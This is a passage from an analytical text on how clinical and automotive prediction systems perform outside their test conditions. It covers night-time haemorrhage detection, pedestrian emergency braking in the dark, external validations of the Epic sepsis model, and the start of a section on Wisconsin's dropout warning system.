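There is little evidence on how these detectors affect patients. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI detection of intracranial hemorrhage saves lives* (2021) reports on a study at Sheba Medical Center in Israel, which compared patients with bleeds in the year before it adopted a detector with those in the year after. Deaths, readmissions and disability all declined, but the comparison can't separate the detector's effect from the effects of everything else that changed between the two years. The Alabama results also make it hard to assume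 that faster reports caused the decline.

### Night scans in Poitiers and Mardin

There are good reasons to expect different results at night. Routine appointments stop while accidents and strokes continue, which changes the mix of patients and often the prevalence of haemorrhage. Staff may use portable equipment, which some of the X-ray models had learned to recognize. Fewer experts are on duty. In Poitiers, for example, a resident (a radiologist in training) writes a preliminary report after midnight, and a senior radiologist checks it in the morning.

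No named hospital seems to have published a clear night-time failure of an imaging model. Poitiers and Mardin have both published results by shift, with opposite findings.

Mabit and colleagues give figures for all scans and for scans taken between midnight and 8:29 a.m. Subtracting the second set from the first gives the results for the rest of the day.

| Poitiers | Night | Rest of the day |
|---|---|---|
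| Scans | 164 | 518 |
| Bleeds | 21 | 77 |
| Bleeds caught | 19 (90.5%) | 68 (88.3%) |
| False alarms among scans without a bleed | 6 of 143 (4.2%) | 40 of 441 (9.1%) |

The software did slightly better at night on both measures. But with only 21 bleeds, each one caught or missed changes the sensitivity by almost five percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for night-time sensitivity runs from 71.1% to 97.4%, so the data are compatible with software that misses nearly three in ten bleeds at night. If the true sensitivity at night were 80%, the software would still catch at least 19 of 21 bleeds about 18% of the time, and if it were 75%, about 7% of the time.

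To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 88% by day to 78% at night, a study would need about 220 bleeds from each period. Poitiers recorded 21 night-time bleeds in five months, so collecting enough would take more than four years. Its 164 night-time scans are more informative about false alarms, because 143 of them had no bleed. The confidence interval for the night-time false-alarm rate is 1.9% to 8.8%, so a large increase at night is unlikely.

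In Mardin, performance declined from day to evening to night. Sensitivity fell from 94.8% by day to 91.4% at night, specificity from 91.2% to 87.1%, and AUC from 0.962 to 0.908. The night group had 96 patients. The published percentages imply that about 56 of them had a bleed, so the lower sensitivity amounts to roughly two additional missed bleeds. Damar and colleagues call the comparison exploratory.

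Some of the paper's numbers are also inconsistent. It gives a specificity of 87.9% for all patients, but the specificities for the three shifts can't average to that, because so few patients came at night. It also reports a statistically significant difference between shifts (p = 0.031), but accuracies of 93.4%, 92.0% and 89.6% would not differ significantly in groups of this size. Damar and colleagues suggest that night-time patients were more complicated and their images had more artefacts, which is plausible but untested. Different equipment can't be the reason, since all the scans came from one machine.

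### A hospital model that raised more false alarms at night

A model that reads no images shows a clearer difference between night and day. Van Der Haas, Roskamp and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an AI Decision Support System for the Emergency Department*, used records from St. Antonius Hospital in the Netherlands to predict which emergency patients doctors would admit to a ward. They tested the model on past visits, so no doctor acted on its predictions. Accuracy was 0.75 for patients who arrived between midnight and 6 a.m. and 0.78 for those who arrived between noon and 6 p.m. The paper's counts show a larger change than these accuracy figures do, although the paper describes performance over the day as consistent.

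| St. Antonius | Night | Afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted, and model predicted it | 1,300 | 6,696 |
| Admitted, but model missed it | 199 | 1,754 |
| Not admitted, but model predicted admission | 637 | 3,061 |
| Not admitted, and model agreed | 1,175 | 10,582 |

The false-alarm rate among patients who did not need a bed was 637 / (637 + 1,175) = 35% at night and 3,061 / (3,061 + 10,582) = 22% in the afternoon. A false alarm was therefore over one and a half times as likely at night as in the afternoon.

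Most of the rise in false alarms at night did not show up in accuracy, because the model also caught more of the true admissions, 87% compared with 79% in the afternoon. Precision was similar, at 0.67 at night and 0.69 in the afternoon, because a larger share of night-time patients needed admission (45% compared with 38%). The diagnostic odds ratio was about 12 at night and 13 in the afternoon, so the model distinguished patients who needed admission from those who did not nearly as well at night. But at the same 50% threshold, it predicted admission more often for both groups. A higher threshold at night could reduce the false alarms, but the model would then miss more admissions.

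### Tired readers

Radiologists make more mistakes at night. *CT interpretation errors more common after hours* (Yee, 2020) reports on a study, led by Anika Patel of the Mayo Clinic in Arizona, of 10,090 body CT scans read by 32 radiologists in specialist training. Errors that affected later care occurred in 2% of daytime readings and 3% of night-time ones. The error rate also rose within each shift, from 1.1% in the morning to 2.6% in the afternoon, and from 2.5% before midnight to 3.7% after it, so hours already worked may matter as much as the time of day.

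A much larger study from Indiana University also found lower accuracy overnight, but its error rates were far lower because it counted only major discrepancies between a first reading and the final report. Pearson's *Radiologist accuracy takes a hit overnight, especially with advanced imaging exams* reports that the study reviewed 5.9 million examinations of all kinds and found rates of 0.15% by day and 0.23% overnight for advanced imaging. For common types of scan, the day and overnight rates were almost equal.

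In the Berlin data, the software found 29 bleeds that the original reports had missed, 25 of them from evenings, nights or weekends. But those hours make up 73% of the week, so about 21 would fall in them even if scans and errors were spread evenly. Kundisch and colleagues do not say how many scans came from each period.

Human error at night can also distort the software's measured performance. The reference standard in Mardin was normally the report of the one radiologist on duty. If that radiologist overlooked a faint bleed at 4 a.m. and the software flagged it, the study would have counted the correct flag as a false alarm.

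For the same reason, software could be most useful at night. The residents in Poitiers worked without it after midnight and missed 3 of the 21 bleeds. The software flagged 2 of those 3. Mabit and colleagues calculate that residents and software together would have had a sensitivity of 95.2% and a specificity of 99.3%. The residents alone had the same specificity, so the calculation assumes that a tired resident would have accepted both correct flags and dismissed all six false ones.

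The opposite danger is that tired readers stop looking carefully at scans without a flag. Suppose a resident working alone finds 86 of 100 bleeds, and the hospital then installs software that flags 76 of them, the same sensitivity as the veterans' system. If the resident recognizes all 76 and searches the other scans as carefully as before, only about 3 bleeds go unnoticed. If the resident relies on the software and finds just a third of the remaining 24, then 16 go unnoticed, two more than without the software. Even a careful resident would probably miss more than 3, because the bleeds that software misses tend to be small and hard for people to see as well.

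In Del Gaizo's survey, only 4 of the 65 radiologists said that they examine a scan less thoroughly after a negative result from the software, and 23 said that the software lowers their risk of overlooking a subtle bleed on a busy shift. Experimental evidence is less reassuring. At the workshop where Flanders spoke, the Emory radiologist Judy Gichoya cited a mammography study in which inexperienced radiologists' performance fell from 80% to 20% when the software gave them a wrong answer.

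## Pedestrian braking in daylight and in the dark

Automatic emergency braking for pedestrians shows more directly than a haemorrhage detector what happens when a system is used outside the conditions in which it was tested, because a car's camera depends on the light around it. A CT scanner works the same way at midnight as at noon, so a detector that does worse at night probably does so because of the patients or the staff. The evidence on outcomes is also better for braking, because the same car models have been on the road with and without it.

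### How the system works and how it got its rating

Most pedestrian braking systems use one or two cameras, and many add radar. Software picks out shapes that look like a person and estimates whether the car is about to hit one. It typically warns the driver first and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't respond.

On a road without street lamps, nearly all the light a camera receives from a pedestrian comes from the car's headlights. Low beams point downwards to avoid dazzling other drivers, so someone in dark clothes may hardly stand out until the car is close. At 25 mph (40 km/h) a car covers 11 metres a second and needs about 8 metres to stop under hard braking. If the system recognizes the person half a second late, the car travels nearly 6 metres further before it stops. Radar sends out its own radio waves and works equally well in the dark, but it gives a much cruder picture of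 shapes.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that American car insurers fund, first rated pedestrian braking systems in daylight. Its staff drove cars towards mannequins on a track. In one scenario an adult crossed in full view, in another a child came out from behind parked cars, and in a third an adult stood in the lane facing away from the car. Speeds ranged from 12 to 37 mph, and a car scored well if it lost most of its speed before reaching the mannequin. The possible ratings were basic, advanced and superior.

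The ratings influenced carmakers. In 2019 IIHS made an advanced or superior rating a condition of its safety awards. That year, three in five of the vehicles it tested offered the system and one in five earned a superior rating, according to IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022). Two years later, nearly nine in ten offered it, and almost half of the systems tested were rated superior.

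### Crashes with and without the system

Cicchino (2022), in *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk*, studied vehicle models from 2017 to 2020 that offered the system as an optional extra. Police in 18 states recorded 1,483 crashes between these vehicles and pedestrians. Vehicles with the system had 24.0 such crashes per 100,000 insured vehicle years, and those without it had 41.6.

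That is a difference of 42%, but some of it comes from the mix of vehicles. Nissans, for example, had high crash rates with or without the system, and they made up a larger share of the vehicles without it. After adjusting for vehicle model, headlights, state, year, and the driver's age and sex, Cicchino found a reduction of 27%, with a 95% confidence interval of 14% to 38%. For crashes that injured the pedestrian, the reduction was 30%.

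Insurance records don't show how much anyone drives in the dark or at high speed. To compare such conditions, Cicchino used the number of times other drivers hit a vehicle from behind as a measure of how much it was on the road:

odds ratio = (pedestrian crashes ÷ rear hits, with the system) / (pedestrian crashes ÷ rear hits, without it)

The overall odds ratio, after similar adjustments, was 0.75, a reduction of 25%. This method would exaggerate the benefit if sudden braking led other drivers to hit equipped vehicles more often. The first method doesn't have that weakness and gave nearly the same result.

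| Condition | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 0.68 | 0.51–0.91 |
| Dawn, dusk, or dark with street lighting | 0.67 | 0.44–1.01 |
| Dark without street lighting | 1.32 | 0.75–2.33 |
| Speed limit 25 mph or less | 0.68 | 0.45–1.02 |
| Speed limit 30–35 mph | 0.66 | 0.46–0.95 |
| Speed limit 40–45 mph | 0.78 | 0.55–1.19 |
| Speed limit 50 mph or more | 1.32 | 0.70–2.50 |
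| Not turning | 0.66 | 0.51–0.87 |
| Turning | 1.10 | 0.71–1.68 |

The system cut pedestrian crashes by about a third in daylight and on lit roads, but showed no sign of a benefit on unlit roads, on the fastest roads or in turns. Crashes involving none of these three conditions fell by 45% to 49%.

The result for unlit roads is uncertain. Only about 70 of the 646 crashes in this analysis happened there, and the confidence interval runs from a 25% reduction to more than a doubling. The claim of "no difference" on unlit roads in IIHS's news release is stronger than the data support. The study does provide evidence that the system was less effective there than in daylight (p = 0.03). Most of the equipped vehicles also had automatic high beams, which should have helped on unlit roads if they had any effect.

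Cicchino compared vehicles with and without the system, so the study can't show whether systems rated superior prevented more crashes than those rated basic, even in daylight.

### Weighting the benefit by where people die

More than three quarters of the pedestrians killed on American roads in 2019 died in the dark. IIHS and HLDI's *Petition for Rulemaking* (2022), which IIHS wrote with its sister organization, the Highway Loss Data Institute, gives the shares for unlit roads in 2020: 14% of all pedestrian crashes, but 36% of the fatal ones. An average over crashes therefore gives too little weight to the places where the system seems to fail. To estimate the effect on deaths, one can weight the reduction in each condition by the share of deaths that occur in it:

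expected reduction = sum of (share of harm in a condition × reduction in that condition)

The table assumes that the system cuts crashes by 32% where there is light and has no effect where there is none.

| | Share of crashes | Share of fatal crashes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight, dawn, dusk or street lighting | 86% | 64% | 32% |
| Dark without street lighting | 14% | 36% | 0% |
| Expected reduction | 28% | 20% | |

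The 28% is close to what Cicchino found for all crashes. The 20% for fatal crashes is much less certain, because it depends heavily on the figure for unlit roads. The reduction in fatal crashes would be 9% if the odds ratio there is 1.32, and 29% if it is 0.75.

Accounting for speed changes the estimate only slightly. In 2019, 48% of pedestrian deaths occurred either on unlit roads at night or where the speed limit was at least 50 mph. If the system prevents none of these deaths but prevents 47% of the rest, as it did for crashes without any of the three difficulties, it reduces total deaths by 52% × 47%, or 24%. This slightly overstates the reduction, since some of the remaining deaths involve turning vehicles.

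A daylight track test is an even weaker guide to deaths than these figures suggest. Fewer than a quarter of the deaths happen in daylight, so a 32% reduction in daylight would prevent at most 8% of all pedestrian deaths. The system also turned out to work under street lamps, which nobody could have known from the daylight rating.

Cicchino's data included too few deaths to analyse separately. For serious and fatal injuries together, one method gave a reduction of 21% and the other 3%, and neither was distinguishable from zero. When IIHS and HLDI left out unlit roads, the two figures rose to 33% and 30%. Cicchino cites an earlier forecast that an optimally designed system could reduce pedestrians' risk of death by 84% to 87%.

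### Testing in the dark

IIHS then repeated its daylight test on eight small SUVs in full darkness. With one exception, their performance generally fell enough to lower a superior rating to advanced with high beams and to basic with low beams.

The exception, a Volkswagen Taos that relied on radar alone, did as well in the dark as in daylight, but its daylight result was the worst of the eight. The two best performers at night, a Toyota C-HR and a Ford Bronco Sport, combined radar with a camera, but three other models with the same combination did no better than the two with only cameras. Good headlights didn't guarantee a good result either, since the C-HR beat every other model on low beams even with headlights that IIHS rated poor. The software presumably accounts for much of the variation.

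IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* reports a similar decline in the first official night-time ratings. IIHS published separate day and night ratings until 2024, and its ratings now emphasize performance at night.

Newer systems do better in night tests on a track. AASHTO Journal's *AAA* reports that the systems tested by the American motoring organization of that name avoided none of the collisions in 2019 and 60% in 2025. The crash study covered vehicles no newer than 2020, so it cannot show how much of this improvement has carried over to real roads.

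### Reflective clothing

A night-time rating can also depend on details of the test. The mannequins in the standard IIHS test wear black shirts and blue trousers. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) varied the clothes and the street lighting across 167 night-time runs with three SUVs from 2023. In each run, an SUV approached a crossing adult mannequin at 25 mph.

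The Subaru Forester hit the mannequin in 2% of its runs, the Honda CR-V in 84% and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%. The table shows the average percentage of their speed that the Honda and the Mazda lost before impact when using low beams. The brighter condition is 20 lux, the level that federal guidance recommends for crosswalks.

| Clothing | Honda, unlit | Honda, 20 lux | Mazda, unlit | Mazda, 20 lux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
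| Black | 0% | 39% | 30% | 84% |
| White | 0% | 62% | 38% | 32% |
| Reflective jacket | 0% | 0% | 53% | 62% |
| Black with reflective strips | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The strips ran along the limbs and joints, where they help human drivers recognize a walking person. Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed at all for the figure wearing them, even under street lighting. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the software may have processed the strips as separate pieces instead of a whole body. Road workers wear a similar pattern, but usually on bright orange or yellow clothing, which the experiment did not test.

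The Honda had earned an advanced rating in the official night test, according to IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025). Kidd and Spivey warn that standard mannequins may encourage carmakers to design their software too narrowly. Such software would resemble the X-ray models that learned a hospital's markers, since it would do well on the test by relying on features that real pedestrians don't always share.

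Three vehicles are too few to show how common the problem is. AAA's 2025 tests also found that high-visibility clothing had mixed effects, from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection. The Forester stopped in time in all but one run, so darkness and reflective clothing don't make every system fail.

### The federal rule

In their 2022 petition, IIHS and HLDI asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, to require pedestrian braking that works in the dark. NHTSA did so in May 2024 with a standard, FMVSS 127. New cars and light trucks must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, and brake for them at speeds of up to 45 mph (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). Most manufacturers must comply by September 1, 2029. Even full compliance would leave a gap at higher speeds. Cicchino's figures imply that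 about 31% of pedestrian deaths in 2019 were on roads with speed limits of 50 mph or more.

The main industry group sued in January 2025, and the court has put the case on hold. On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to September 2031. The agency is still inviting comments, and the 2029 deadline stands unless it adopts the proposal, although its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, reads as though the change were final. The proposal would keep the night-time requirement.

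NHTSA argues that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary government tests, model year 2025 vehicles had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. This is compatible with AAA's finding of rapid improvement, because a system that avoids 60% of collisions at night is much better than one that avoids none but still fails a standard that requires it to avoid them. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes a safety group that calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous.

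### How a track rating differs from an AUC

A track rating is closer to real use than an AUC in that it measures what a whole car does, including its brakes, while an AUC measures how well a model ranks stored cases. But both are single scores from conditions that can differ from those in use, and weighting by harm works for either. A hospital that had measured a detector's sensitivity to each type of bleed separately could weight each figure by the deaths that type causes.

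The comparison is weaker for false alarms, because AUC takes non-cases into account, while all three of the original IIHS scenarios put a mannequin in the car's path. A car that braked for shadows would therefore lose no points. Carmakers say the federal standard would make braking unpredictable, and NHTSA has asked for data on needless braking. Land Line's *NHTSA* describes an open investigation into certain Freightliner trucks, prompted by 18 complaints of automatic braking with no obstacle ahead. In some cases, the truck stopped completely in a traffic lane.

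## The Epic sepsis model: a widely used alarm tested from outside

False alarms are a bigger problem in hospitals than on the road, because a hospital alarm may check every patient several times an hour for a condition that few of them have. The Epic sepsis model is one of the most widely used alarms of this kind. Epic Systems, an American electronic health records company, released it in 2018. According to Fierce Healthcare, 170 of Epic's customers were using it in hundreds of hospitals by 2021, when researchers at the University of Michigan published what they described as its first independent validation.

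Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection, in which the body's inflammatory response damages its organs. Early antibiotics and fluids save lives. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour of delay to a 4% rise in mortality. But no single test detects sepsis, and its signs, such as fever, a fast pulse and low blood pressure, have many other causes. Estimates of the number of cases also differ. *The Epic Sepsis Model Falls Short* (Habib, Lin and Grant, 2021) puts it at nearly 1 million hospitalizations a year in the United States, while Dutta and colleagues put it at 1.7 million.

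### From the health record to an alert

Epic built the original sepsis model from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health-care organizations. Like the subprime default model, it was a logistic regression, with a penalty that keeps its weights small. The software uses data from a patient's record to recalculate a score between 0 and 100 about every 15 minutes.

Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert to staff. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8, and a committee at Michigan chose 6. After an alert, staff decide whether to examine the patient, order tests or start treatment. One of the model's inputs was whether the patient was already getting antibiotics, so a doctor who suspected sepsis and prescribed them could raise the score.

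### The Michigan validation

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) applied the model to 38,455 hospitalizations at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Its AUC was 0.63. Epic's own figures ranged from 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* (Becker's Hospital Review).

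The published counts of hospitalizations, sepsis cases, missed cases and alerts are enough to fill in the whole confusion matrix.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached 6 | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Score stayed below 6 | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. It flagged 6,971 hospitalizations, 18% of the total, and 843 of those involved sepsis. Precision was therefore 12%, so staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Specificity was 83%. These results match the percentages in the paper and in later summaries. Accuracy was 80%, compared with 93% for a rule that flags nobody.

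The model flagged about 22 patients a day, two or three of whom had sepsis. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) mentions that the 2021 study left out hospitalizations in which the model could alert staff, so hardly any of these flags can have interrupted anyone. The 6,971 flags therefore show the workload that the threshold would have created if staff had received the alerts.

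Wong, Otles and colleagues also examined whether alerts would have given doctors new information. Of the 843 septic patients the model caught, only 183 had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 flags. Healthcare Innovation reports that 60% of the septic patients the model missed were treated in time anyway. These figures imply that the model flagged about 39% of the septic patients who were treated promptly, but only 21% of those whose treatment was late, for whom an alert could have made the most difference.

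### How labels and timing raised the developer's score

Epic had counted a patient as septic if the hospital billed for sepsis. Wong, Otles and colleagues instead used clinical criteria. A patient had to meet the surveillance definition of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or have a diagnosis code together with signs of inflammation and organ damage within six hours of one another. Karandeep Singh, who helped lead the study, said in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition of sepsis was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

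A billing code shows that a patient had sepsis at some point during the stay, but not when it began. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics, the score jumps from 4 to 9 at 12:15, and the patient meets the clinical criteria at 1 p.m. With a billing label, the jump counts as a correct prediction, and so would a rise that came only in the evening. The Michigan validation used only scores from before the patient met the clinical criteria, which would exclude the evening rise but still count the jump at 12:15, even though the doctor had already ordered antibiotics.

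Kamran and colleagues measured how much this matters in 77,582 Michigan hospitalizations from 2018 to 2020, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. They evaluated the same model three times with different cut-off times. The strictest evaluation used only the model's scores from before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, meaning an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, which builds up when tissues lack oxygen.

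| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before clinicians acted | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The first AUC is higher than any Epic had reported, so timing alone can explain the gap between Epic's results and Michigan's, even if Michigan's patients were not unusual. Becker's reports that the 2021 study had already removed scores from after clinicians intervened, but that study's AUC of 0.63 matches the second row, and Kamran and colleagues were the first to apply the stricter test.

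In the third row, flagged patients were about as likely to have sepsis as patients picked at random. Clinicians had acted before the criteria were met in 85% of the sepsis cases, so most of the model's apparent performance came from scores calculated after they had noticed the problem. The model used the clinicians' orders as a shortcut, much as the collapsed-lung detector used chest drains.

Some of the fall to 0.47 has a less worrying cause, which is that patients without sepsis were usually scored for longer. Kamran and colleagues used each hospitalization's highest score before the cut-off. Patients with sepsis met the criteria after a median of 5 hours, while those without it stayed for a median of 86 hours, so many of them had far more chances to get a high score. If every patient had a 5% chance of reaching the threshold by accident in any six-hour period, 5% of patients would reach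 it in one period and 51% in fourteen.

A comparison model used only vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and earlier visits, so it could not respond to doctors' new orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, when the researchers applied the stricter cut-off. This suggests roughly 0.09 of the Epic model's 0.15 drop came from having fewer and earlier scores, and the rest from its dependence on clinicians' actions.

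The model's performance also varies between hospitals. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that it did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested the model in two county emergency departments in Texas, where it caught 14.7% of cases with a precision of 7.6% and a median warning time of zero minutes.

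### More alerts in the spring of 2020

The alerts became a practical problem when COVID-19 arrived. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted them in four health systems, including Michigan's. The total number of alerts per day rose by 43% between the three weeks before each system's first COVID-19 case and the three weeks after it. Alerts per patient rose by even more, because the hospitals had cancelled elective surgery and had fewer patients (Healthcare Purchasing News, *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, 2021). If the number of patients fell by a fifth, for example, alerts per patient would have risen by 79%.

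According to EHRIntelligence, Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many. It later resumed alerts from the original model, then adopted a redesigned version in 2024.

The extra alerts were not necessarily false. COVID-19 can cause sepsis, and it also causes fever and fast breathing. Kamran and colleagues cite evidence that the model ranked patients with and without COVID-19 about equally well, even though the number of alerts differed greatly between the two groups. A hospital that monitored only AUC might therefore have seen nothing wrong while its nurses were overwhelmed. Singh said in University of Michigan IHPI's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that even well-resourced hospitals can respond to only so many alerts.

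### Epic's reply

Epic objected that the Michigan researchers had inflated the number of false alarms by setting a low threshold. But their threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range, and a higher one would have missed even more than the 67% of cases missed at 6. The threshold also can't explain the low AUC. Epic answered the complaint that the model was secret by saying that customers can see its formula and inputs.

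The company also pointed to a study of about 11,500 patients elsewhere, in which the model was associated with lower mortality. Dutta and colleagues discuss what appears to be the same study, in which the odds of death in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower after the alerts began than before. However, the study identified sepsis from billing codes, and staff watching for sepsis may diagnose more mild cases, which lowers the death rate among diagnosed patients even if nobody's treatment improves. The model's AUC in that study was 0.83, at the top of Epic's range, as one would expect because Epic used the same kind of label.

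Better evidence for Epic's model comes from an emergency department in Cleveland. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* (2021) reports that patients whose doctors received the alerts got antibiotics sooner and spent fewer days in hospital. The study assigned patients at random, so other changes in care probably don't explain the result. It also sent the alerts to pharmacists, who could help get the drugs to the patient, and this may have mattered as much as the model's accuracy. So an alarm with a low AUC at one hospital can still be useful at another. However, Kamran and colleagues cite another study in which the model did not speed up antibiotics.

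### The redesigned model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and each hospital can fit it to its own past patients. It also replaces the billing codes with Sepsis-3, a clinical definition based on suspected infection and new organ damage. By August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 organizations still had the original.

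In an early test in the Cleveland emergency department, published in 2025, the new version had an AUC of 0.90 and the old one 0.77. Wong, Currey and colleagues then followed 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems after each had switched to the new version (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). For comparison, they set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the study.

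| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUC before clinicians acted | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Threshold | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before sepsis | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

The new version did better than the old one at every site, where the old version's AUCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Unlike the old version, it also kept most of its AUC when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians acted. Its precision was still low. MetroHealth had the highest AUC but not the highest precision, because sepsis was rarer there. A score of 14 at Michigan meant the same as a score of 37 at Emory, so a hospital that used another's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few.

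The 60% figure excludes some of the patients who fell ill fastest. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if blood count results are not yet available, and the study excluded patients who became septic in that time. They made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. Catching 60% of the remaining 70% amounts to 42% of all cases.

The new version was also live during the study, which may have inflated its measured performance. Under Sepsis-3, an infection counts as suspected when a doctor orders cultures and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both for a patient with failing organs, the patient can be recorded as a sepsis case that the model predicted. Wong, Currey and colleagues found no significant change in the recorded rate of sepsis after the switch, which makes a large effect less likely.

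Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem with a silent trial, in which the model scored live patients but nobody saw the scores. The trial covered 198,494 encounters at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham in 2024. They compared the scores with three definitions of sepsis: Sepsis-3, the CDC's surveillance definition, and one based on federal rules for reporting hospital quality. The table uses the best-balanced threshold for each definition.

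| Definition | Share with sepsis | AUC | Precision | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| Federal quality rules | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| CDC surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

Under the Sepsis-3 definition, the model caught 82% of cases but flagged 21% of all encounters, or about 250 patients a day across the nine hospitals. Roughly one in nine of the flagged patients had sepsis or would develop it. Precision did not exceed 50% at any threshold.

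These AUCs are not directly comparable with the 0.63 from 2021, which came from hospitalized patients. In the silent trial, 68% of encounters were emergency visits by people who then went home, and only 0.3% of those visits involved sepsis. Many of the patient pairs used to calculate the AUC therefore compared a very sick patient with someone who had a minor complaint. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, who are harder to tell apart, the AUC was 0.75.

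Dutta and colleagues also repeated the test of Kamran and colleagues, and conclude that the new version did not get significantly worse when they counted only scores from before treatment. That is true when the cutoff is the order for blood cultures or antibiotics, but when it is the first lactate test, the AUC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75. PR AUC rose from 0.24 to 0.38, so the mix of patients had probably changed too, and the fall in AUC doesn't by itself prove that the model was relying on doctors' actions.

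Another evaluation, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), found an AUC of 0.86 and a precision of 14.5%, or about six false alerts for each true one. None of the 2026 studies measured whether the new version saves lives.

### TREWS and the meaning of a confirmed alert

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed a rival system, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which asks clinicians to evaluate each alert and record whether they agree. Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022), in *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes*, studied 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals, all of whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. In-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the others, after adjustment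 for recorded differences such as severity of illness.

But TREWS had flagged the patients in both groups, so the study compared prompt and slow responses to an alert and had no group without alerts. Clinicians also decided which alerts to confirm, and they may have confirmed those for patients who would have done better anyway.

Suppose half of 200 septic patients have typical symptoms and a 10% risk of death, while the other half have confusing symptoms and a 20% risk. Clinicians promptly confirm alerts for 80 patients in the first group and 40 in the second, but confirmation doesn't affect survival. The expected number of deaths is 16 among the 120 patients with a confirmed alert (13.3%) and 14 among the other 80 (17.5%). Mortality is 4.2 percentage points lower after prompt confirmation only because clinicians confirmed more alerts in the lower-risk group.

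Adjustment removes such a difference only to the extent that the records capture it, and it is hard to tell from a database how puzzling a patient looked at the bedside. Quick responses may also be more common on well-staffed wards, where patients get better care in other ways. But if clinicians respond fastest to the patients who look closest to death, the comparison would understate the benefit of a prompt response.

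Studies of other alarms make a real benefit plausible. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found that the risk of death was 19% lower with an alert system (confidence interval 9% to 29%). Because this average covers many different systems, we cannot use it to determine how much of the 3.3 points was due to TREWS.

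## Dropout warnings in Wisconsin: accurate predictions and unchanged outcomes

Like a sepsis alert, a warning that a child may drop out of school helps only if staff respond and the response works. The right response is also less well defined than a course of antibiotics. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's Department of Public Instruction ran a Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) for the state's public schools. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) found that the system's predictions were fairly accurate, but its estimated effect on graduation was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

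### How the system worked

DEWS used more than 40 facts about each middle-school student to estimate their chance of graduating from high school on time. These included attendance, test scores, suspensions, changes of school, race, family income and averages for the student's year group. Every year, the department refitted its models to the five most recent year groups whose outcomes it knew. Because graduation comes years after the prediction, the eighth-grade model for 2020–21 was fitted to data on students who were in eighth grade from 2011–12 to 2015–16.

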